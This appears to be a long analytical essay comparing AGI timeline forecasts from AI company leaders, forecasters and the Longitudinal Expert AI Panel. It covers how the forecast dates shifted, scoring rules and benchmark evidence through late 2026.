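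Mark Zuckerberg has avoided giving a date for superintelligence. In October 2025 he told investors that other people's estimates ranged from a few years to seven or more, and that Meta would build data centres early in case the shortest estimates were right. Alexandr Wang, his less cautious chief AI officer, wrote after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that AI would soon automate its own improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*.

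Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, thinks AGI has arrived. He first said so on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, after Fridman described AGI as an AI that could build a company worth a billion dollars. In September Huang said GPT-6 Astra marked AGI's arrival, though Astra came out six months after the podcast.

Elon Musk wrote on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he did not name the model he meant or give specific evidence. Twelve weeks earlier, he had forecast superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027. Either he has since brought his date forward by more than a year, or he now means something less by superintelligence.

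Yann LeCun replied with the argument he had used against Musk in 2024, that AI still cannot learn to drive the way a 17-year-old does. He added that robots cannot match an eight-year-old, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* quotes readers who objected that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's argument is a good one against the claim that AI can do everything people can, but it is weaker against forecasts that cover only digital work.

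LeCun's disagreement with the others over large language models is more about method than dates. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, with a chance of much longer, and that this was close to what Altman was then saying. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons was that AI agents could not yet learn continually from experience. He thought this and the other problems could be solved, but slowly.

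| Speaker | Date of statement | What he expects | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full cognitive range of the brain | 2028 or 2029 |
| Amodei | Early 2026 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | 2027 to 2029, at about even odds; 90% by 2036 |
| Altman | February 2026 | Early versions of superintelligence | Possibly about 2028 |
| Pachocki | November 2026 | AI that speeds up its own development | Possibly 2027 |
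| Musk | August 2026 | Superhuman AI for everything digital | End of 2027 |
| Musk | November 2026 | Superintelligence, undefined | Already here |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Automation of most tasks in office jobs | February to August 2027 |
| Zuckerberg | October 2025 | Superintelligence | No date of his own |
| Huang | March and September 2026 | AGI | Already here |
| LeCun | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, or much longer |
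| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person | About 2035 |

The last two statements are old for a field that changes this fast. Either man might give an earlier date today.

### How far the dates have moved

Hassabis's forecasts are the best recent series for calculating slip, which is negative when a forecast date moves earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists three forecasts: five to ten years away (December 2025), around 2030 or possibly sooner (May 2026), and 2028 or 2029 (October 2026).

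The midpoint of the first range is June 2033. The midpoint of two to three years from October 2026 is April 2029. His date therefore moved 50 months earlier in ten months:

slip = −50 / 10 = −5

The early end of his range moved by 26 months and the late end by 74, so the slip is between −2.6 and −7.4, depending on which part of the range one uses. Most of the movement came before May. The Chinese news site The Paper reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and that in June he said three to five years, give or take one.

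But the midpoint of a loose range may not be what he believed. In July 2025 he told Fridman there was about a 50% chance of AGI within five years, which gives a date of July 2030. Measured from that statement, his date moved 15 months earlier in 15 months, a slip of −1. His view probably changed much less than the newspaper comparison of "five to ten" years with "two to three" suggests.

| Speaker | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change in date | Slip |
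|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | December 2025: 5 to 10 years | October 2026: 2 to 3 years | 50 months earlier | −5.0 |
| Hassabis | July 2025: even odds within 5 years | October 2026: 2 to 3 years | 15 months earlier | −1.0 |
| Altman | September 2024: "a few thousand days", taken as 2,000 | February 2026: a couple of years | 25 months earlier | −1.5 |
| Amodei | January 2025: 2026 or 2027 | Early 2026: 1 to 3 years | About 7 months later | 0.6 |
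| Musk | April 2024: end of 2025 | August 2026: end of 2027 | 24 months later | 0.8 |
| Huang | March 2024: within 5 years | March 2026: already here | 36 months earlier | −1.5 |

Only Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts have roughly the same target at both dates. Altman's target changed from "superintelligence" to "early versions" of it, and if his "few thousand days" meant 3,000, his slip would be −3.4. Huang's changed from passing any test people take, in 2024, to building a company. Suleyman has also given two forecasts, but the earlier one, from December 2024, was for AGI in five to ten years, and the later one, for the automation of office tasks, is too different for a comparison to mean much.

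In early 2025, Amodei named the earliest date of the group. He has since moved it slightly later, while Hassabis started with a later date and has moved it earlier. Their dates are now about a year apart. The two forecasts are not independent, because both men watch the same rivals' releases and benchmarks and have discussed their dates on stage together.

Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI more seriously. This gives him a motive, separate from raising money, to emphasise the early end of his range, though it doesn't mean he states dates he disbelieves. A reader who corrects his forecasts only for commercial incentives would miss this motive.

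### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks how 15 forecasters changed their dates, between 2023 and April 2026, for roughly the point when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It includes those who had published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty. They include Hassabis, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, the Metaculus community and several independent researchers.

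Most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved theirs later, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had worked together on the *AI 2027* scenario. Only Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier, including FutureSearch. Its author attributes this change mainly to rapid progress at Anthropic.

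The comparison is rough. The author admits that it is a stretch to say some of the forecasters use this definition, and he rounded the dates of their statements to four points in time. He also chose people he considers to have good records and left out most famous company leaders because they rarely give precise forecasts or update them.

He adds that a good forecaster should not be able to predict which way their next revision will go. The reason is that today's probability should already be the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow:

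p today = P(good news) × p after good news + P(bad news) × p after bad news

Suppose Anna gives AGI a 40% chance by 2030 and is about to see the results of a new model. She thinks good and bad results are equally likely, and would move to 50% after good ones and 30% after bad ones. The average is 40%, so her forecast is consistent. If she would instead move to 60% after good results and 50% after bad ones, the average is 55%, so her 40% is too low by her own estimates and she should say 55% now.

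This rule applies to the average revision, so it can still be predictable whether a forecast is more likely to move earlier or later. For example, someone who gives AGI a constant 6.7% chance of arriving each year has an average arrival date about 15 years away. There is a 93.3% chance that the coming year passes without AGI and the average date moves one year later, and a 6.7% chance that AGI arrives about 14 years before the expected date. Weighted by their probabilities, the small move later and the large move earlier cancel out.

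Sensible forecasters should therefore tend to drift slightly later in uneventful years and move earlier only in response to news, so the revisions of 2025 are little reason to doubt their judgment. In early 2026 they all moved earlier, but they were reacting to the same models, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen. And since the group moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, assuming that each revision would go the same way as the last would not have helped much in predicting them.

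Repeated moves by one person are more suspicious. Musk's dates for self-driving cars moved back about a year every year, and anyone could have improved on his forecast by adding a year or more. Hassabis's recent dates have moved earlier instead. At a slip of −5, the date moves five years earlier for each year that passes, so the expected wait shrinks by six years. At that rate, the two and a half years left in October 2026 would be gone by about March 2027. He surely does not believe that, but if he expects to keep "updating nearer and nearer", his present date is too late by his own reasoning. The FutureSearch author noticed the same problem in himself, writing that he felt he knew which direction he would move next.

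### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, on the day it announced a revised agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI set itself two targets: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the company might totally fail to meet them. Palazzolo asked about the second target the next day in *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?*

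These are plans, so a company can move people and computing power towards the target and choose which version of it to aim for as the date gets closer. A forecast of AGI by 2028 also depends on whether the problem can be solved, however much a company spends. OpenAI has not moved its March 2028 date, but firms often keep a target until shortly before they miss it. Neither Altman nor Pachocki has given a probability of meeting the date.

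On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, by its own measurements. The company defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by agents for each day of work by its human researchers.

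OpenAI set its own target and judged for itself whether it had met it, but the target still has some value because OpenAI named the month eleven months ahead and would have been embarrassed to announce nothing. However, "intern" could describe many levels of skill, and OpenAI published its detailed definition with the result. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. It is doubtful that a system that usually needs help with a day's work can do several days' work, unless "under human direction" allows for a lot of help.

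OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was much better evidence of skill, because the company committed to a number that could turn out to be wrong. OpenAI could do the same for 2028 by giving an outside organisation a list of research tasks now, with a required success rate and a limit on human help.

The 3.1 figure also measures the quantity of work, not how much research has sped up. If a day of agent work were worth a day of a researcher's time, OpenAI would be producing 4.1 times as much research as its staff could alone. Pachocki doesn't claim a gain close to that. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that he attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. Much of the agents' work must therefore be worth less than the researchers' own, or be work that nobody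 would have paid a person to do.

### Time horizons and Anthropic's index

Leaders who expect AGI by about 2028 often point to the length of the tasks that AI can do. In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, OpenAI wrote that models had gone from tasks that take a person seconds to tasks that take more than an hour, and that it expected them to do tasks of days or weeks "soon". METR measures this as a time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters can extend the trend by counting doublings, as Moravec did with computing power.

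METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. Models would reach that horizon in July 2028 at a recent rate of one doubling every four months, or in April 2030 at the 2019 to 2025 average of about seven months per doubling. Depending on how much of the trend one uses, the projected date is close to either Hassabis's current date or his previous one.

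METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its tests include too few long tasks. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon will reach a working year about nine months after the 50% horizon does, even at the faster rate. Moravec assumed that intelligence would arrive with the hardware, and forecasters who use time horizons have to assume that a system able to finish a well-specified year-long project could do everything else a job requires.

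Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. However, Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a model may overstate how much of a project was its own idea.

Anthropic has also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress and has not found one. The two results are compatible. If AI instantly did 26% of a fixed amount of work, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the pace. This calculation leaves out new experiments that AI may make worthwhile, but Anthropic has to buy computing power for each of them. The absence of a doubling is the more useful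 finding for predicting when AGI will arrive, because most forecasts that it will arrive very soon depend on AI speeding up its own development.

Labs disagree about how much AI is contributing to its own development. In a Financial Times interview published on 30 November, Kavukcuoglu attributed the recent jump in Gemini's abilities to AI's help in developing its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had attributed OpenAI's faster progress mainly to other causes. Google may be further ahead in automating research, or Kavukcuoglu may be describing the same kind of help more enthusiastically. Neither lab has published enough for outsiders to tell.

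### What the November proofs add

Several people, including Legg, have changed their forecast dates because of the mathematical results of November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a candidate framework for quantum gravity and several other results, all within ten days. According to the article, people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

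Wang draws the boldest conclusion, that models will be able to automate all of AI research. He argues that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis has more raw intelligence than almost any other field demands, and he called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the hypothesis (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He adds that by late 2024, when AI did very well on a hard school mathematics contest, it had more than enough raw intelligence for everyday engineering and business but lacked context and practical know-how.

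That last point undercuts his forecast. If models have been intelligent enough for ordinary office work since 2024 and still have not taken it over, something other than intelligence must be holding them back, and more intelligence might not remove it. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. The original Riemann proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so the model could find its mistakes without waiting for anyone. Inc. Russia notes that physics, chemistry and biology require real experiments, which AI can't shorten in the same way. AI research is in between, since its experiments run on computers but can take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

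Even so, the results count against the idea that company leaders always expect too much. In November 2025 OpenAI forecast "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones only in 2028 and beyond. If mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the more significant discoveries began at least a year before 2028.

Pachocki's experience suggests how hard it is to turn private results into a date. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he recalls that OpenAI's first convincing results with reasoning models came in mid-2023, more than a year before the company released o1. He spent that night at the office coming to terms with the idea that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive "in our lifetime". He had some of the best inside information about AI at the time, but it did not lead him to a more specific date.

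Pachocki is still cautious about what the next models will do. Exame reports that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they would be. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability the model gives to the right token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4, and would be about 50% at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

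### Pauses and shelved releases

The people who give these dates can also change them. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to go beyond common limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and rises and falls with the model's loss. He did not specify the first limit. Altman endorsed the idea, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models.

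Pachocki had already asked for voluntary slowdowns in September, on the same day that OpenAI announced its research intern. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes both announcements. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki accepts that defending against dangerous AI built by others is a good reason to keep training smarter models quickly, but he calls racing forward at all costs absurd.

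An agreed limit would be hard to enforce. Labs test their models on different data, so their perplexities are not comparable, and a lab can make a model more capable after its initial training without changing its perplexity much. But if labs did agree to a limit, every forecast of AGI by 2028 might fail for a reason unrelated to the forecaster's understanding of the technology.

A leader could account for a possible pause by giving conditional forecasts. Suppose a leader thinks AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2028 without a pause and a 30% chance with one, and that a pause has a 25% chance of happening. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the labs paused and AGI did not arrive by 2028, a scorer could use the 30% forecast. Leaders almost never give separate forecasts, which leaves them free to blame a pause afterwards. It also makes their dates less useful to a government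 deciding whether to require a pause, because it needs to know what would happen without one.

Shelving a release can lead insiders and outsiders to date the same breakthrough differently. In September OpenAI dropped plans to launch the successor to GPT-6 Astra after it did worse in safety tests. The model existed, but the public could not use it or check what it could do. If a lab built an AGI and kept it internal for a year, its chief executive could say the forecast had come true on time, while outsiders would date its arrival to the release.

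### Who would declare that AGI has arrived?

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, so OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit, a test that is easy to audit but measures sales more than intelligence.

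The October 2025 terms between OpenAI and Microsoft required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose some of its research rights and OpenAI would no longer have to share revenue with it. The panel would have provided a judgment from outside OpenAI, but the companies did not publish its criteria. Later terms removed the link to AGI. By September 2026, when Greg Brockman called AGI a spiritual concept, what OpenAI owed Microsoft no longer depended on it.

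Benchmarks have not settled whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, based on a score of 99.9%, but Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare models. OpenAI can fairly argue that people should judge a system with the tools it would normally use, and ARC Prize can fairly argue that a comparison needs the same conditions for every system. Even an agreed score would not settle the question, because ARC-AGI-3 tests only how well a system learns unfamiliar games.

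That leaves individual leaders to announce AGI, and their views match their companies' interests fairly well. Brockman's company made Astra, and Huang's sells the chips that such models need. Hassabis and Legg, whose company competes with OpenAI, think AGI is still to come, though both held demanding definitions of it long before Astra existed. Kavukcuoglu says that building AGI remains Google DeepMind's guiding ambition and that nobody agrees on what it is. When Hassabis's three years run out in October 2029, he and his critics could look at the same system and disagree about whether he was right.

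## Expert panels and forecasters compared with company leaders, 2025 to 2026

Company leaders choose their own definitions of AGI and when to speak, so their predicted dates are hard to compare with anyone else's. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, asks many kinds of people the same questions at the same time. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that it plans to run for at least three years.

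### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the panel's first three surveys. The 339 experts who completed at least one survey were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part.

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, lead authors of the best-reviewed conference papers, prominent economists, core contributors to leading models, engineers at well-funded AI companies and think-tank researchers. It also invited the people on *Time* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. Invitees could suggest others, and the institute asked them to name two people they would expect to disagree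 with.

Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of the original invitees but 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed, though weighting can't show what the lab staff who declined would have said.

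Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Each survey has five or six questions, so the median expert spent less than ten minutes per question, far less than people spent in the 2022 tournament.

Most questions name a data source that will settle them. If the data don't exist when the time comes, the panellists estimate the true value. Probabilities get a Brier score. For quantities, forecasters usually give a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile, and the institute scores each one separately. If the forecast for percentile τ is x and the outcome is y, then

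loss = τ(y − x) if y is above x

loss = (1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x

For example, the median expert's 25th percentile for the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 was 9%. If the true share is 17%, the loss is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If it is 1%, the loss is 0.75 × 8 = 6. Setting the 25th percentile too high therefore adds three times as much loss as setting it too low by the same amount. Forecasters minimise their expected loss by choosing the value they believe the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, so the rule rewards honesty, as the Brier score does.

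### A 23% chance, or 23% of the votes?

Murphy and colleagues compare the panel's forecasts with public statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis. They summarise the leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That summary doesn't fit Hassabis, who was still saying five to ten years in August 2025.

The closest question on the panel described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

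- Slow progress: AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, but rarely solves difficult problems in a new way.
- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid progress: AI outperforms every freelance programmer, finishes years of research in months or less, and can write a prize-worthy novel. Robots can fix the plumbing in any home.

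In the first version of the paper, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. By these figures, the experts were much less confident than the leaders. However, the rapid scenario requires more than some leaders have predicted. Amodei's "powerful AI" doesn't have to be able to fix plumbing, for example, so an expert could agree with his date and still think the rapid scenario unlikely.

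The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

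If P is an expert's probability of rapid progress, the expected vote share is

share = P × a + (1 − P) × b

where a is the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if it were the best description, and b is the share who would choose it if it were not. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of panellists would recognise rapid progress and 10% would see it where there was none. A predicted share of 23% then means P is about 16%. If the expert thinks that only 60% would recognise it and nobody would see it wrongly, the same 23% means P is about 38%. The two numbers are certain to match only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous.

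One of the paper's authors replied that the wording let the institute reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. Another forum user, titotal, then helped persuade the institute that its description of the result was wrong. At the start of December 2025, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The corrected figure can't be compared directly with a leader's probability, but it is some evidence that the panel doubted the earliest dates. Experts who were nearly sure of rapid progress would presumably have expected most of their colleagues to notice it.

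The post also objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, and that panellists had no option for stagnation. Metaculus users, for instance, expected household robots of roughly the kind in the slow scenario only in mid-2032. The choice of scenarios may therefore have pulled answers towards faster progress. The paper's author replied that panellists choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If experts disagree that much about what AI can do now, their answers about 2030 must partly reflect that disagreement.

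### Do people in the industry expect faster progress?

If company leaders name early dates because of what they see inside their labs, their staff should also expect faster progress than outsiders do. The panel's forecasts can be used to test this. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly meant faster progress and compared all six pairs of the four expert groups on each, making 408 comparisons.

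Only 32 of the comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold, about 20 would be expected by chance even if the groups were identical. Half of the comparisons involved the industry group, so industry staff differed significantly from another group in at most 16% of their comparisons. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the results cast doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people at AI companies are optimistic.

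The industry group includes more than frontier lab staff, though. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. Another 21 worked for other leading model developers or heavily funded AI companies, or had contributed to a leading model. The institute moved many of the rest, such as academics who had since taken jobs in industry, into the group from other categories.

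Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparing subgroups makes differences harder to detect. A standard approximation shows how much harder. With groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level will find four times out of five is about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations

The smallest difference the test would probably detect is 0.45 standard deviations between 76 industry staff and 76 computer scientists, and 0.65 between the 20 people at the five big companies and the other 319 experts. On the scenario question, the middle half of experts' answers ran from 10% to 30%, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points if the answers followed a bell curve. The whole industry group would therefore have to differ from the computer scientists by about 7 points, and the 20 from the other experts by about 10, for the test to probably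 detect it. Not everyone answered every survey, so the real comparisons were less sensitive than this.

But the test could have detected a very large difference. If the 20 lab staff had answered 70% while everyone else gave answers centred on 23%, the industry group's average would have been about 35%, and the comparison with computer scientists would probably have been significant. The result is reasonable evidence that most lab staff on the panel did not share the confidence of the boldest leaders, though it doesn't rule out that they expected somewhat faster progress than other experts.

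The staff with the most relevant knowledge may also be missing. Several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, as one participant in the 2022 tournament did after learning GPT-4's score. Chief executives may also know things that most of their employees do not. The result is still evidence against the simpler claim that working at an AI company is enough to make someone expect AGI soon.

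The experts' forecasts also depend partly on the leaders' forecasts. When the institute asked whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, the experts who thought it likely cited Hassabis most often, who had said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one. Others ignored or dismissed his claim, and one complained of "corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Some also held the leaders' past forecasts against them, including one who called Amodei's prediction about 90% of code "a fantastic dud".

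Superforecasters and experts also gave similar answers. Their forecasts did not differ significantly in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress in 26% and more in 4%. One of the larger gaps was over driverless taxis, which the median expert expected to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. Superforecasters expected more from drugs discovered by AI, forecasting that they would make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

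Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. A quarter of them thought the chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was about 30% or lower, and another quarter thought it was at least 81%. The views of one computer scientist and one economist are therefore a poor guide to the views of their professions.

### What AI can do and what it does to the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same three scenarios to a new sample in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The 121 experts in the final sample were only about 2.5% of the 4,866 contacted.

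This time respondents divided 100% between the scenarios according to how likely a panel was to judge each the best match, so the answers are probabilities. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The economists' figure is well below the 23% from LEAP. The different respondents may explain some of the gap, but a predicted vote share also tends to be higher than the probability for an unlikely scenario, because people expect it to get a few votes even if it doesn't win.

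Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. This fits the LEAP result but adds little about lab staff, because most of the analyses combine industry and policy people as "AI experts". Only 27 respondents were from industry, so comparing them with the economists would probably miss any difference smaller than about 0.64 standard deviations.

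The survey is more useful for separating what AI will be able to do from what will happen to the economy, because respondents forecast economic growth overall and then under each scenario for AI progress. Economists expected growth of 2.5% a year in 2045–2049 overall, and 3.5% if AI progress is rapid. AI experts expected 3.0% and 5.3%.

Economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, equivalent to some 10 million jobs, to AI. Amodei has said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of what highly capable AI would do, not how soon it would arrive. An economist could therefore accept Amodei's date for powerful AI and still reject his forecast for jobs.

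### A median of 2050 or 2057

The LEAP panel forecast AGI itself in its eighth survey, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

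The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. To include it, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises evenly from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, that happens in about 2057. This is the date to compare with an ordinary median year. It is approximate because it combines the median answers to separate questions, and perhaps no single panellist holds exactly this view.

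Even so, the gap between the panel and the leaders is very large. Amodei gave roughly even odds of powerful AI by 2029, and Legg gives a 65% chance of minimal AGI by 2028. By contrast, the median expert gives about a 20% chance of the panel's version by 2039.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. The panel defines it as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it can cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Legg's minimal AGI only has to match typical people, and OpenAI's Charter covers most valuable work rather than every job.

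The word "every" makes a big difference. Suppose AI reaches the required standard in 95 of 100 occupations by 2032, but doesn't reach it in the last one until 2048. Someone using OpenAI's definition might say AGI arrived by 2032, but the panel's definition would not be met until 2048. The system also has to be on sale, which rules out models that a lab keeps to itself. More than half the panel must also agree that the system qualifies, and the arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that reaching agreement could take some time.

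Hassabis and the panel seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve, not only about what counts as AGI. His standard for AGI is also demanding, and he still expects it in 2028 or 2029.

The panel has at least moved in his direction. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

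### Early dates without a lab to run

Some people outside the labs give dates much closer to the leaders'. 80,000 Hours found in December 2024 that Metaculus users gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the *AI 2027* scenario, after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, citing a tweet about AGI timelines, notes that his colleague Eli Lifland had a median of around 2031 at the time of the tweet.

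Epoch AI also describes a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025. The website AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040.

None of these groups has a frontier lab to promote, so the wish to raise money can't be the only reason people predict early dates. Selection may be a better explanation, since people who subscribe to a newsletter about AI progress probably expect a lot of it, as do people who join AGI companies.

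A forecaster can also expect rapid progress on tests without expecting AGI soon, so two forecasters could agree on every benchmark score for the next year and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. Epoch AI explains that his disagreement with Lifland is largely about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards HLMI.

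### How the panel's forecasts are turning out

A few of the panel's forecasts can already be checked, at least partly, and the experts seem to have underestimated progress on benchmarks.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | 33% | At least 33% |
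| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| First 80% time horizon of 8 hours or more | 2030 | Open |
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, by the end of 2030 | 75% | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |

LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The panel made its forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected by the end of 2030.

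This was a bad miss, but the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more right about one time in 20, and with several such models, the chance that at least one would do so is higher. According to a comment on the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but three different ones between them. By that measure, GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems that AI could solve by two. The panel's forecast was still too low, though perhaps by less than the four years implied by the table.

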